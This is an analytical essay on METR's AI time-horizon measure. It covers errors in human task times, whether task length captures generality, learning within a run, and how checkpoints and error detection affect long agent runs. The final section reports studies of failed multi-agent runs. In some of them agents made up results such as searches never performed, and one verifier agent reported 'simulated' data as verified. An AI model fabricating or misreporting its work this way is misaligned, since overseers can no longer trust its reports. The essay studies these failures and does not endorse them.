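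METR published results from a new task suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also added more open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which models do less well.

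If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours can do tasks that take a capable newcomer roughly four and a half to seven hours, or most of a working day, with 80% reliability. The agent will probably finish them in much less time. In March 2025, the corresponding 80% horizon was around 15 minutes at most.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original seven-month rate. The record has grown somewhat more slowly than the new rate implies. It stood at about an hour in March 2025, and reaching 27 hours took 4.75 doublings over twenty months, or one every 4.2 months. This is only a crude check, since the two horizons come from different suites and METR measures models some time after their release.

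### How far off the human times may be

METR's formula treats the human time of each task as an exact number, even if it comes from one or two contractors or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of ten hours could then be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

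Leaving out failed attempts is one source of error in estimates of human time. If ten people try a task and five finish it, the other five would probably have needed longer, so the average of the successful times is too low. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than a professional would in their own job. These two errors have opposite effects, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

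The doubling time is more stable because it depends on ratios between models. If every human time in the suite were half the correct value, every model's true horizon would be twice the published figure. But a new model with eight times the horizon of an old one would still have eight times the horizon, and the three doublings between them would have taken just as long. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises the estimates for all the models together.

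This also limits how much the errors matter to someone following progress. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon overstated by that factor makes AI look a little over four months more advanced than it is. The gap between contractors and maintainers is larger, equivalent to 8 to 15 months of progress. Either error could be serious for a company deciding whether an agent can do a particular job this week.

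An error that grows with the length of the task would also affect the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, though the public data cannot test this. They would have finished sooner than typical contractors, so the recorded times for the longest tasks would be too short. The horizons of the newest models depend most on those tasks. If a record horizon that METR puts at 16 hours should be 32, models have gone through five doublings since the one-hour mark instead of four, and the true doubling time is a fifth shorter than the published one.

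A change of tasks has already moved the trend by more than ErnestScribbler's variations did. METR calculated doubling times for three periods with both the original suite and Time Horizon 1.1:

| Period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using the original estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

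The first row barely changed, partly because METR had not retested the oldest models. For the later periods, the doubling time fell by about a fifth because the gap between earlier and later models widened. For example, on the original suite, a version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a difference of four doublings. On the revised suite, their horizons were 3.6 and 214 minutes, a difference of nearly six doublings. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and chance variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to a change in its testing software.

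The choice of suite also affects how one reads the latest result. The doubling time METR reported in November, 3.6 months or about 110 days, is much shorter than the original headline figure of seven months. But it is almost the same as the original suite's estimate for the period since 2024, and longer than the 89 days from Time Horizon 1.1, so it does not show by itself that progress sped up during 2026.

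METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks when it updated the suite, and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the revised suite an improvement and may well be right. But timing people more carefully cannot determine which tasks belong in the suite, and nearly all of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

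## The case that no measure of length captures generality

Although METR tests little besides technical computer work, many people read its chart as a chart of AI in general. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that optimists have used the chart to claim that AGI is close. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do well, including unfamiliar ones. Neither the hours an agent runs nor the hours a person would need for the same work depend on how many kinds of task the agent can do.

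Statisticians and psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, or whether a measure captures what people say it measures. A vocabulary test can measure vocabulary very accurately and still be little help in choosing who should run a hospital. Similarly, a time horizon could be an excellent measure of software skill but a poor measure of progress toward AGI.

### Whether longer tasks are harder

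Deborah Raji, who studies how researchers evaluate AI systems, objects that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer. Copying a telephone directory takes days, but anyone who can copy one line can do it. Finding the error in a one-page proof might take a mathematician ten minutes, but most people couldn't do it.

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call the time horizon an arbitrary measure in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). The time a person takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length, while the time they take to answer a question depends on the reasoning it needs, how well they know the subject and what they can look up. Marcus and Davis suspect that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of such tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 succeeds at half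 of each. They also ask where songwriting belongs on the scale, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* similarly questions whether anyone could describe the unusual productivity of Isaac Newton or James Watt as a longer time horizon. That seems unlikely, since many less productive people have also spent years on one problem.

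METR's rules for choosing tasks deal with some of these cases. METR would treat counting the words in a long passage as a short task done many times, because many people could divide the passage between them. Songwriting has no clear standard of success that a program could check, so METR would exclude it from its suite. The rules keep the scale consistent, but only by leaving out a kind of work that a general system should be able to do.

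Researchers can test whether human time tracks difficulty among the remaining tasks. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, did so with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated difficulty from the AI systems' successes and failures. They used item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A task that only the strongest systems solve counts as difficult, even if a person can do it quickly.

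The simpler of their two models is

logit(p) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p and t mean the same as in METR's formula, α is the system's ability, and β is a slope that all the systems share. The function f converts human time into difficulty, and it can curve but never decrease. If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an agent with a 3-minute horizon, typical 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder than typical 3-minute tasks, so a small gain in ability can raise its horizon tenfold. Another tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger gain because tasks keep getting harder over that range. The two rises look the same size on METR's logarithmic chart.

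Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was an accident of the data by repeatedly fitting their models to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicting the results on the rest. Both models did better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are mainly from GPT-4's generation. For the strongest systems, the curve and the straight line gave nearly the same results. The correction therefore changes how fast progress looks in the middle of the chart more than the latest horizons.

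Raji's objection is correct in principle, but Fithian and Nguyen found that human time predicts difficulty well across METR's whole suite of tasks. Human time still leaves out much of what determines whether a system succeeds, as GPT-5's failures, which were concentrated in particular tasks, already suggested. In 83% of system-task pairs, all of the system's attempts had the same result, whereas METR's formula predicts about 60% if the attempts are independent.

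Nguyen and Fithian give the measure only limited support. They list five questions about the construct validity of a time horizon and test two, whether human time predicts difficulty and whether the same ratio of horizons means the same thing everywhere on the scale. For the other three, they assume that the tasks represent real ones, that a single number for ability is enough, and that human time has a consistent meaning. Marcus and Davis object mostly to these three assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship to continue for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

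### A horizon belongs to its set of tasks

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus pointed out that a horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos does not show that the model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR agrees that the figure applies only to the kinds of task it tests, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

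The differences can be large even among computer tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* compares two examples from 2025. On OSWorld, a set of simple jobs such as changing settings and editing files through a normal screen, people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

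Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng studied such differences systematically in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). They fitted the same kind of curve that METR uses for software to nine benchmarks for which they could estimate how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark published only overall scores, they assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks. The results for individual benchmarks are therefore rough.

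In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Part of the gap may have come from poor tools, since OSWorld reported that 75% of the failures it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, which Kwa and Cheng had to measure differently, took about 20 months to double.

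A time horizon made no sense for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, for a model from 2024. But a question about a long film may depend on a single scene, and the number of steps needed to answer it doesn't grow with the film's length. To test whether irrelevant footage explained the result, METR also counted only the parts of each video that mattered to the question, but success still barely fell with length. Kwa and Cheng used video length because they had no timings of people answering the questions, and such timings might have predicted difficulty better.

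Task length may also be a weak predictor of AI success in many ordinary office tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgments of answers that 41 language models gave to text-based tasks from nearly every field of American work. People with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the answer without changes. They judged that managers would accept 60% of answers overall, and the rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same analysis to METR's data, success fell four times as steeply with task length.

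A horizon is hard to interpret when the success rate falls this slowly as tasks get longer. For the best models of mid-2024, the predicted success rate fell from 67% on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of about five days. That trend would give a 50% horizon of tens of hours, but the 80% horizon stayed below about five minutes throughout the study, which ran to the autumn of 2025. On METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon was only four to six times as long as the 80% horizon.

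Flat lines also make small gains in success rate look like rapid growth in task length. The task length that models could handle at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's original trend. But the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in length, so one doubling requires them to rise by just 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.08, which is enough to raise a success rate from 60% to 62%. With the steeper slope from METR's data, a doubling would require a rise from 60% to about 67%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in the success rate, which rose by about 8 to 10 points a year.

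Fields of work differed both in average success and in how success changed with task length. Among tasks that text could help with, average success ranged from about 50% in law to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. In about half of the 22 fields, the researchers found no statistically clear relationship between length and success. In law, the estimated success rate rose slightly with length. Since the models succeeded at about half of the legal tasks whatever their length, their 50% horizon in law could be almost any number.

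| Kind of task | Horizon or success rate | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes (2025) | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter (2025) | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | 67% success on videos of 30 to 60 minutes | No meaningful horizon |
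| Text-based tasks from many occupations | 60% success on 1.5-hour tasks (mid-2024) | Doubling every 2.7 months, but the curve is almost flat |

These occupational tasks differ from METR's in ways that could make length matter less. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the researchers asked for answers of no more than 700 words. A five-day job whose result fits on two pages may involve a lot of reading and waiting that a model can skip. The models also did not have to open files, use software or deal with other people, and long jobs often go wrong in those steps. The study is good evidence that the time a task takes a person means something different outside software, but it doesn't test whether agents can carry out long projects in those fields.

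Defenders of the time horizon reply that the trend matters more than the level. Kwa and Cheng found exponential or faster growth in every domain for which they could calculate a horizon, and Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by similar amounts in most fields of work. If nearly everything improves together, the trend in software tasks can show roughly how fast AI as a whole is improving.

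This is a reasonable defense of the chart as an indicator of pace, but it is weaker as a claim about AGI, which would have to match skilled people in the slow fields too. The benchmarks available to Kwa and Cheng probably also favored fast-moving fields, because researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and tasks that are cheap to run and score are easy to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appeared in the benchmarks.

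### Autonomy and breadth as separate dimensions

Google DeepMind's framework for progress toward AGI does not use length. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classify a system by its performance, or how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, or the range of tasks it does that well. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one does as well as the top 10%. Higher levels require matching the top 1% or outperforming everyone. A system at any level can be narrow or general. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, was near the top for performance but narrow. In 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at the lowest general level, "emerging", because it was competent at only some tasks.

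The framework grades autonomy separately, by how people and an AI system divide the work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a system need not be autonomous to count as general under this framework. A system could answer almost any question as well as an expert but act only when asked. Nor does working alone for a long time make a system general, since a thermostat can run unattended for years while only controlling temperature.

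Morris and colleagues require a general system to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help. The second requirement can shorten unsupervised runs. An agent that notices an ambiguous instruction after twenty minutes and asks about it ends its run, while one that guesses wrong and continues until the evening has a longer run but shows less of the required judgment.

The division into narrow and general is crude. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it for treating breadth as a yes-or-no property. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered.

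*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of breadth. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems on ten abilities drawn from research on human intelligence tests, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, the ability to keep new information from recent experience.

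On METR's original suite, GPT-5's time horizon was sixteen times that of a version of GPT-4. The AGI score only roughly doubled between the two generations, and three of its ten parts (storing long-term memories, retrieving them, and speed) did not change. These results are consistent, since the AGI score has a fixed maximum and the time horizon has none. But the time horizon alone doesn't show that GPT-5 lacked an ability nearly every adult has.

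A total can also hide such a gap. A system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on the tenth would score 90% and might be useless for any job that needs the tenth. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile instead of a total. Their protocol compares a system with a broad sample of adults on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. A system that falls below the adult median on any one of them counts as having a significant weakness. They treat speed separately and prefer faster systems, giving the example that most users would rather have a software bug fixed within a minute than after six hours. So far this is mostly a plan for measurement. The published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and good tests of learning, attention, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking are still scarce.

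The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, covers a wide range of existing models. It combines dozens of benchmarks, from mathematics to general knowledge, by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model scores above 50% on a benchmark when its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. The index does not use human completion times, so it can include tests on which nobody has timed a person. However, its units have no meaning outside the index, so an employer cannot picture a ten-point gain as they can a two-hour task. Epoch once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later, after changing the scale, a score of 150.

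The wider measure can also make progress look less dramatic. Marcus cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos is close to the existing trend on Epoch's index, although its time horizon had caused alarm. But the index is only as broad as its tests, and many of the benchmarks from 2024 onward concern mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. A model that is especially good at those therefore gains more on the index than one that improves at everything else.

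Removing the unit of time doesn't make the measure broader either. Fithian and Nguyen plotted each system's estimated ability on METR's tasks without converting it to minutes. Once rescaled, their plot nearly matched METR's chart. A measure of generality needs a wide range of tasks, whatever units it uses.

One objection to separating autonomy from generality is that some definitions of AGI require both. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system that needed constant direction would not qualify, however much it knew. Long jobs can also require a wide range of skills. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and asking it to turn that into $1 million within several months. To do so honestly, it would have to choose a product, negotiate with suppliers, write advertisements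 and deal with complaints. An agent that succeeded would have shown much more generality than one that spent the same months on a formal proof.

That reply works for some long jobs, and it shows why duration alone isn't enough. The business and the proof could take equally long, by the clock or in human time. The business tests generality because it involves many kinds of work, and a researcher could test much of that variety with separate short tasks.

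### Learning during a run

A person who spends eleven days on a project is usually better at it by the end. An AI agent may not be, because its notes and files grow but the underlying model normally stays the same.

The central argument of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, is that language models do not improve at a job the way human employees do. Patel argued that employees are valuable mainly because they pick up context, study their own failures and make small improvements as they practice. The essay compares using language models to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. The student leaves at the first mistake, and the next has to play from written notes about what went wrong, so the notes can become very good without any student learning to play.

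An agent that works through many context windows is in a similar position. It carries experience from one window or project to the next as text. For example, Claude's November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem started with 47 lemmas from the August proof because people supplied them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested individual abilities and found the same weakness in GPT-5, which scored zero for storing long-term memories. GPT-5 could have run for days despite that score.

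In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organizations. He sees this as a limit on the speed of progress, since a company can't speed up a year of dealing with its customers by buying more computers. In the same conversation, Ajeya Cotra suggests that more capable systems might transfer what they learn from fields with plentiful data to fields with scarce data. If they do so well enough, they may need little practice in each new workplace.

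Agents can also learn a lot within a single context window. A model that has never seen a company's way of labeling invoices can often follow it after reading three examples. Written notes preserve some of what an agent learns this way, just as a new employee learns partly from a predecessor's notes. It is much less clear how well notes can preserve a skill that nobody can fully put into words, such as knowing which of a client's complaints are serious.

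Patel has since become much more optimistic about the pace of AI. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

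That progress shows that a system can reach the highest level in at least one field without learning the way an employee does. But mathematics may be unusually favorable, because most of what a mathematician needs to know is in print and theorems don't depend on how a particular office works. The change of forecast is therefore only indirect evidence about jobs in which people learn mostly from colleagues and customers. The new forecast could still be right about those jobs, for instance if AI systems that do AI research find a better way for models to learn from experience.

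### One job for a year or a thousand jobs for ten minutes

Suppose a water company installs a program that reads the pressure in a pipe once a minute and closes a valve if the pressure is too high. The program runs for a year without human intervention. A second system receives a thousand jobs of kinds it has not encountered before, such as finding out why a spreadsheet's total is wrong, explaining a Portuguese lease to a tenant, and playing a hand of a card game from a page of rules. Each job would take a capable person about ten minutes. The system spends two minutes on each and gets 950 right.

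| Measure | Valve program | Thousand-job system |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 8,760 hours | About 33 hours in sequence, or 2 minutes with a thousand copies |
| Total human time | 8,760 hours | About 167 hours |
| Human time of the longest connected task | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Kinds of task | 1 | Up to 1,000 |

Measured by runtime, the valve program is more than 250 times ahead. METR's rule about independent pieces of work removes most of that misleading lead, because the program has done a one-minute task 525,600 times. Under the same rule, the second system's work counts as a ten-minute task done a thousand times. This puts it ahead of the valve program but far behind an agent that can debug software for eight hours and fails at the lease and the card game. Human time ranks the first two systems sensibly, but the second would get the same ten minutes if all thousand jobs had been spreadsheets.

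The share of unfamiliar jobs that an AI system gets right is better evidence of its generality than the length of time it can work unsupervised. If a company tested the system on a thousand jobs drawn at random from a very wide range of work, a result of 95% would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Choosing that range would be the difficult part, because results on puzzles would reveal little about office work. The result would also not show whether the system could learn from the first hundred jobs to do the next hundred better, or could manage a single project for a month. A firm that wanted to replace an engineer with the system would still have to test it on a long job.

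## The case that checkpoints and error handling matter more than duration

A system that can do every part of a long job may still fail the whole job, because one bad mistake can ruin everything that follows. Many engineers who build agents therefore care less about how long an agent runs than about what happens after it makes a mistake. Of two runs that each last about ten hours, one may lose only a minute because the agent caught its mistake within that time, while the other may be worthless because nobody caught the mistake.

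### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent makes ruinous errors at a constant rate of λ per hour of work. Its chance of working for T hours without one is

e^(−λT)

where e is about 2.718. If λ is 0.5, the agent makes one such error every two hours on average. It has a 61% chance of getting through one hour, an 8% chance of getting through five, and a 0.7% chance of getting through ten. Doubling the length of the job squares the chance of success.

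Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that this formula could explain METR's results. On this view, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task only a quarter of the time, because it has to get both days' work right.

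A constant failure rate also fixes the ratios between time horizons. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to a third, given the noise in the data.

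The formula fit people less well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the data pooled people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

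### Whether the error rate is constant

By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had abandoned the assumption that the error rate is constant. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/s)^k). Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the error rate stays constant during the task (k = 1) or falls (k below 1). The analysis estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

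The choice of formula matters most to users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about seven minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 25 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are very uncertain.

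*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't establish that an agent's error rate falls during a task. If the rate did fall, an agent that had got through the first few hours would probably finish. Suppose that an agent makes errors at a constant rate of one per hour on half of all tasks and one every ten hours on the other half. It succeeds at 64% of one-hour tasks overall. A single constant rate that matches this figure predicts 1% success on ten-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds at 18% of them, nearly all from the easier half. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that errors became rarer as a task went on.

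Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations, because differences between tasks make runs of one task succeed or fail together. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that error rates fall within tasks. For each of the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. Support for a rising rate was weaker in the newer data, and it disappeared for the strongest models there when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

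These estimates also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each result depends on the one before. The experiments show that a model can be more likely to get the same step wrong when it is part of a longer task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48. The first 24 steps were identical, but the model got them all right in 697 of 800 short runs and only 573 of 800 long ones. Three more experiments, one with a different model, had results in the same direction. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The models had no tools and did nothing like a day of office work, so the effect may differ in size for agents.

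An agent's own mistakes can also raise its error rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each step the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B got nearly every first step right, but made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs.

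To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the hundredth step. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models made new ones. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a correct history, became less accurate after a faulty one. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the same pattern, so a text full of wrong sums tends to continue with another wrong sum.

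Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that did not reason, removing the earlier answers from the history also helped, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Assuming a constant error rate is therefore a simplification, and for some models an optimistic one, but it is good enough to show the effect of recovering from errors.

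### What a saved checkpoint changes

A saved checkpoint is a stored state of the work to which an agent can return after an error. For a coding agent, it might be a copy of all the project's files together with the agent's notes. Suppose that the agent notices every error at once. Without checkpoints it must start again from the beginning each time, and the expected time to finish T hours of work is

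(e^(λT) − 1)/λ

With λ = 0.5 and T = 10, the agent needs e⁵, or about 148, attempts on average, and all but the last end in an error. Errors come once every two hours, so 147 of them take about 295 hours. If the agent instead saves its work at the end of each of n equal segments, an error costs only the progress made since the last save. The expected time becomes

n(e^(λT/n) − 1)/λ

With ten one-hour segments, the job takes about 13 hours. An agent with a tenth of the error rate and no checkpoints would also need about 13 hours. In general, dividing a job into n segments saves as much time as dividing the error rate by n. Someone who knows only that an agent finished a ten-hour job can't tell whether it had a very good model or an ordinary one that saved its work every hour.

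Zhao's arithmetic experiments give a small example of how checkpoints can help. When Qwen3-8B was given steps 25 to 48 as a new task, along with the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to roughly that of the first 24 steps of a short task. The restart may have helped partly because it removed the earlier reasoning from the context. In practice, someone or something has to confirm that the intermediate value is correct.

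Saving also takes time. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* gives a more general formula, due to John Daly, that includes this cost. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) also counts the time needed to restore the saved state. Ignoring that, if each save takes C hours and the agent works for w hours between saves, the expected time is

(T/w) × (e^(λ(w + C)) − 1)/λ

For the same ten-hour job with one error every two hours, the results are:

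| Work between saves | Expected time if saving is free | Expected time if each save takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10.1 hours | 36.0 hours |
| 10 minutes | 10.4 hours | 16.0 hours |
| 30 minutes | 11.4 hours | 13.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 13.0 hours | 14.4 hours |
| 5 hours | 44.7 hours | 46.8 hours |
| 10 hours | 295 hours | 307 hours |

A simple rule, known as Young's or the Young–Daly rule, gives a good interval without a table. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) derives it by adding up two kinds of waste. Saving takes C out of every interval, so longer intervals reduce this cost. But an error destroys half an interval of work on average, so longer intervals make each error more expensive. The total is smallest when the interval is about

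√(2C/λ)

With five-minute saves and an error every 120 minutes, that is √(2 × 5 × 120), or about 35 minutes.

Engineers use the rule when they train large language models, because the machines often break down during the weeks of training. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a system of 504 graphics processors that failed once every 56 hours on average and took 18 to 32 seconds to save its state. In the early phases, its operators saved about a third as often as the rule recommends. They later shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, and saving and lost work then took up 1.82% of the time, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

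The same reasoning works for language-model agents, at least in controlled tests. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a similar rule for agents that check their work at intervals and go back after a failed check. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and their forecasts, made from separate data, correctly identified the best interval at every level of checking overhead they tried. An ordinary program checked each segment of work in these tests, but many real jobs have no such program.

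A person can do the checking instead, though in the rule's terms each save then takes much longer. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when a person should inspect the work. In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, participants finished 13.5% sooner when they checked at intermediate points than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred checking at intermediate points. Checking every step would have been tedious, and a participant in an earlier interview said "I'd rather do it myself" about that arrangement.

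The rule also affects how to interpret a long stretch without review. If reviews are no harder to arrange than before, an operator who follows the rule would make the stretch ten times longer only after the agent's error rate fell a hundredfold, which would be a large improvement. But the best interval also grows when reviews become harder to arrange, for example because the only person who understands the project is busy, so a firm could leave its agent alone for longer even though the agent had not improved.

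### Detection decides whether the result is right

These formulas assume that the agent notices every error immediately, which is reasonable when a computer crashes but much less so when an agent misreads a contract and continues with the wrong date.

Specialists in large scientific computations call mistakes of the second kind silent errors. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) explains that people often can't tell when a silent error occurred, so they don't know which saved checkpoint is still valid. An agent may save the wrong date with the rest of its work and reload it every time it restarts.

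Suppose the agent from the earlier example now works in ten one-hour segments, with a check at the end of each. The check never rejects a good segment, but it catches only a share c of the bad ones. The agent redoes any segment that fails. A segment comes out right on a single attempt with probability q = e^(−0.5), or about 61%, and the chance that an accepted segment is right is

q/(q + (1 − c)(1 − q))

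All ten must be right, so the chance of a correct final result is this number to the power of ten.

| Share of bad segments that the check catches | Expected working time | Chance that the final result is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 hours | 0.7% |
| 50% | 12.4 hours | 6% |
| 90% | 15.5 hours | 53% |
| 99% | 16.4 hours | 94% |
| 100% | 16.5 hours | 100% |

The last run time is longer than the earlier 13 hours because the agent now discovers an error only at the end of the hour. Going from a 90% check to a 99% check adds less than an hour to the run but nearly doubles the chance that the result is correct. The length of the run is therefore a very poor guide to whether to trust the result.

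Checking more often can't make up for checks that miss errors. If the agent checked its work every few seconds with the same 90% catch rate, the chance of a correct result would rise only from 53% to about 61%. One error in ten would still get through, which is equivalent to working without checks at a tenth of the original error rate. Checks may also miss the same kind of mistake repeatedly, which would make the results worse.

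Failures of real agents suggest that detection is often the weak point. The example of the agent that renamed its own account comes from Wang and colleagues, whose main study covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They had Claude read the complete record of each run and trace the failure back to the earliest mistake that led to it. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, this mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another 67%.

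Failures most often began with a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information (40 of the 95 runs). In another 25 runs, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never performed. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

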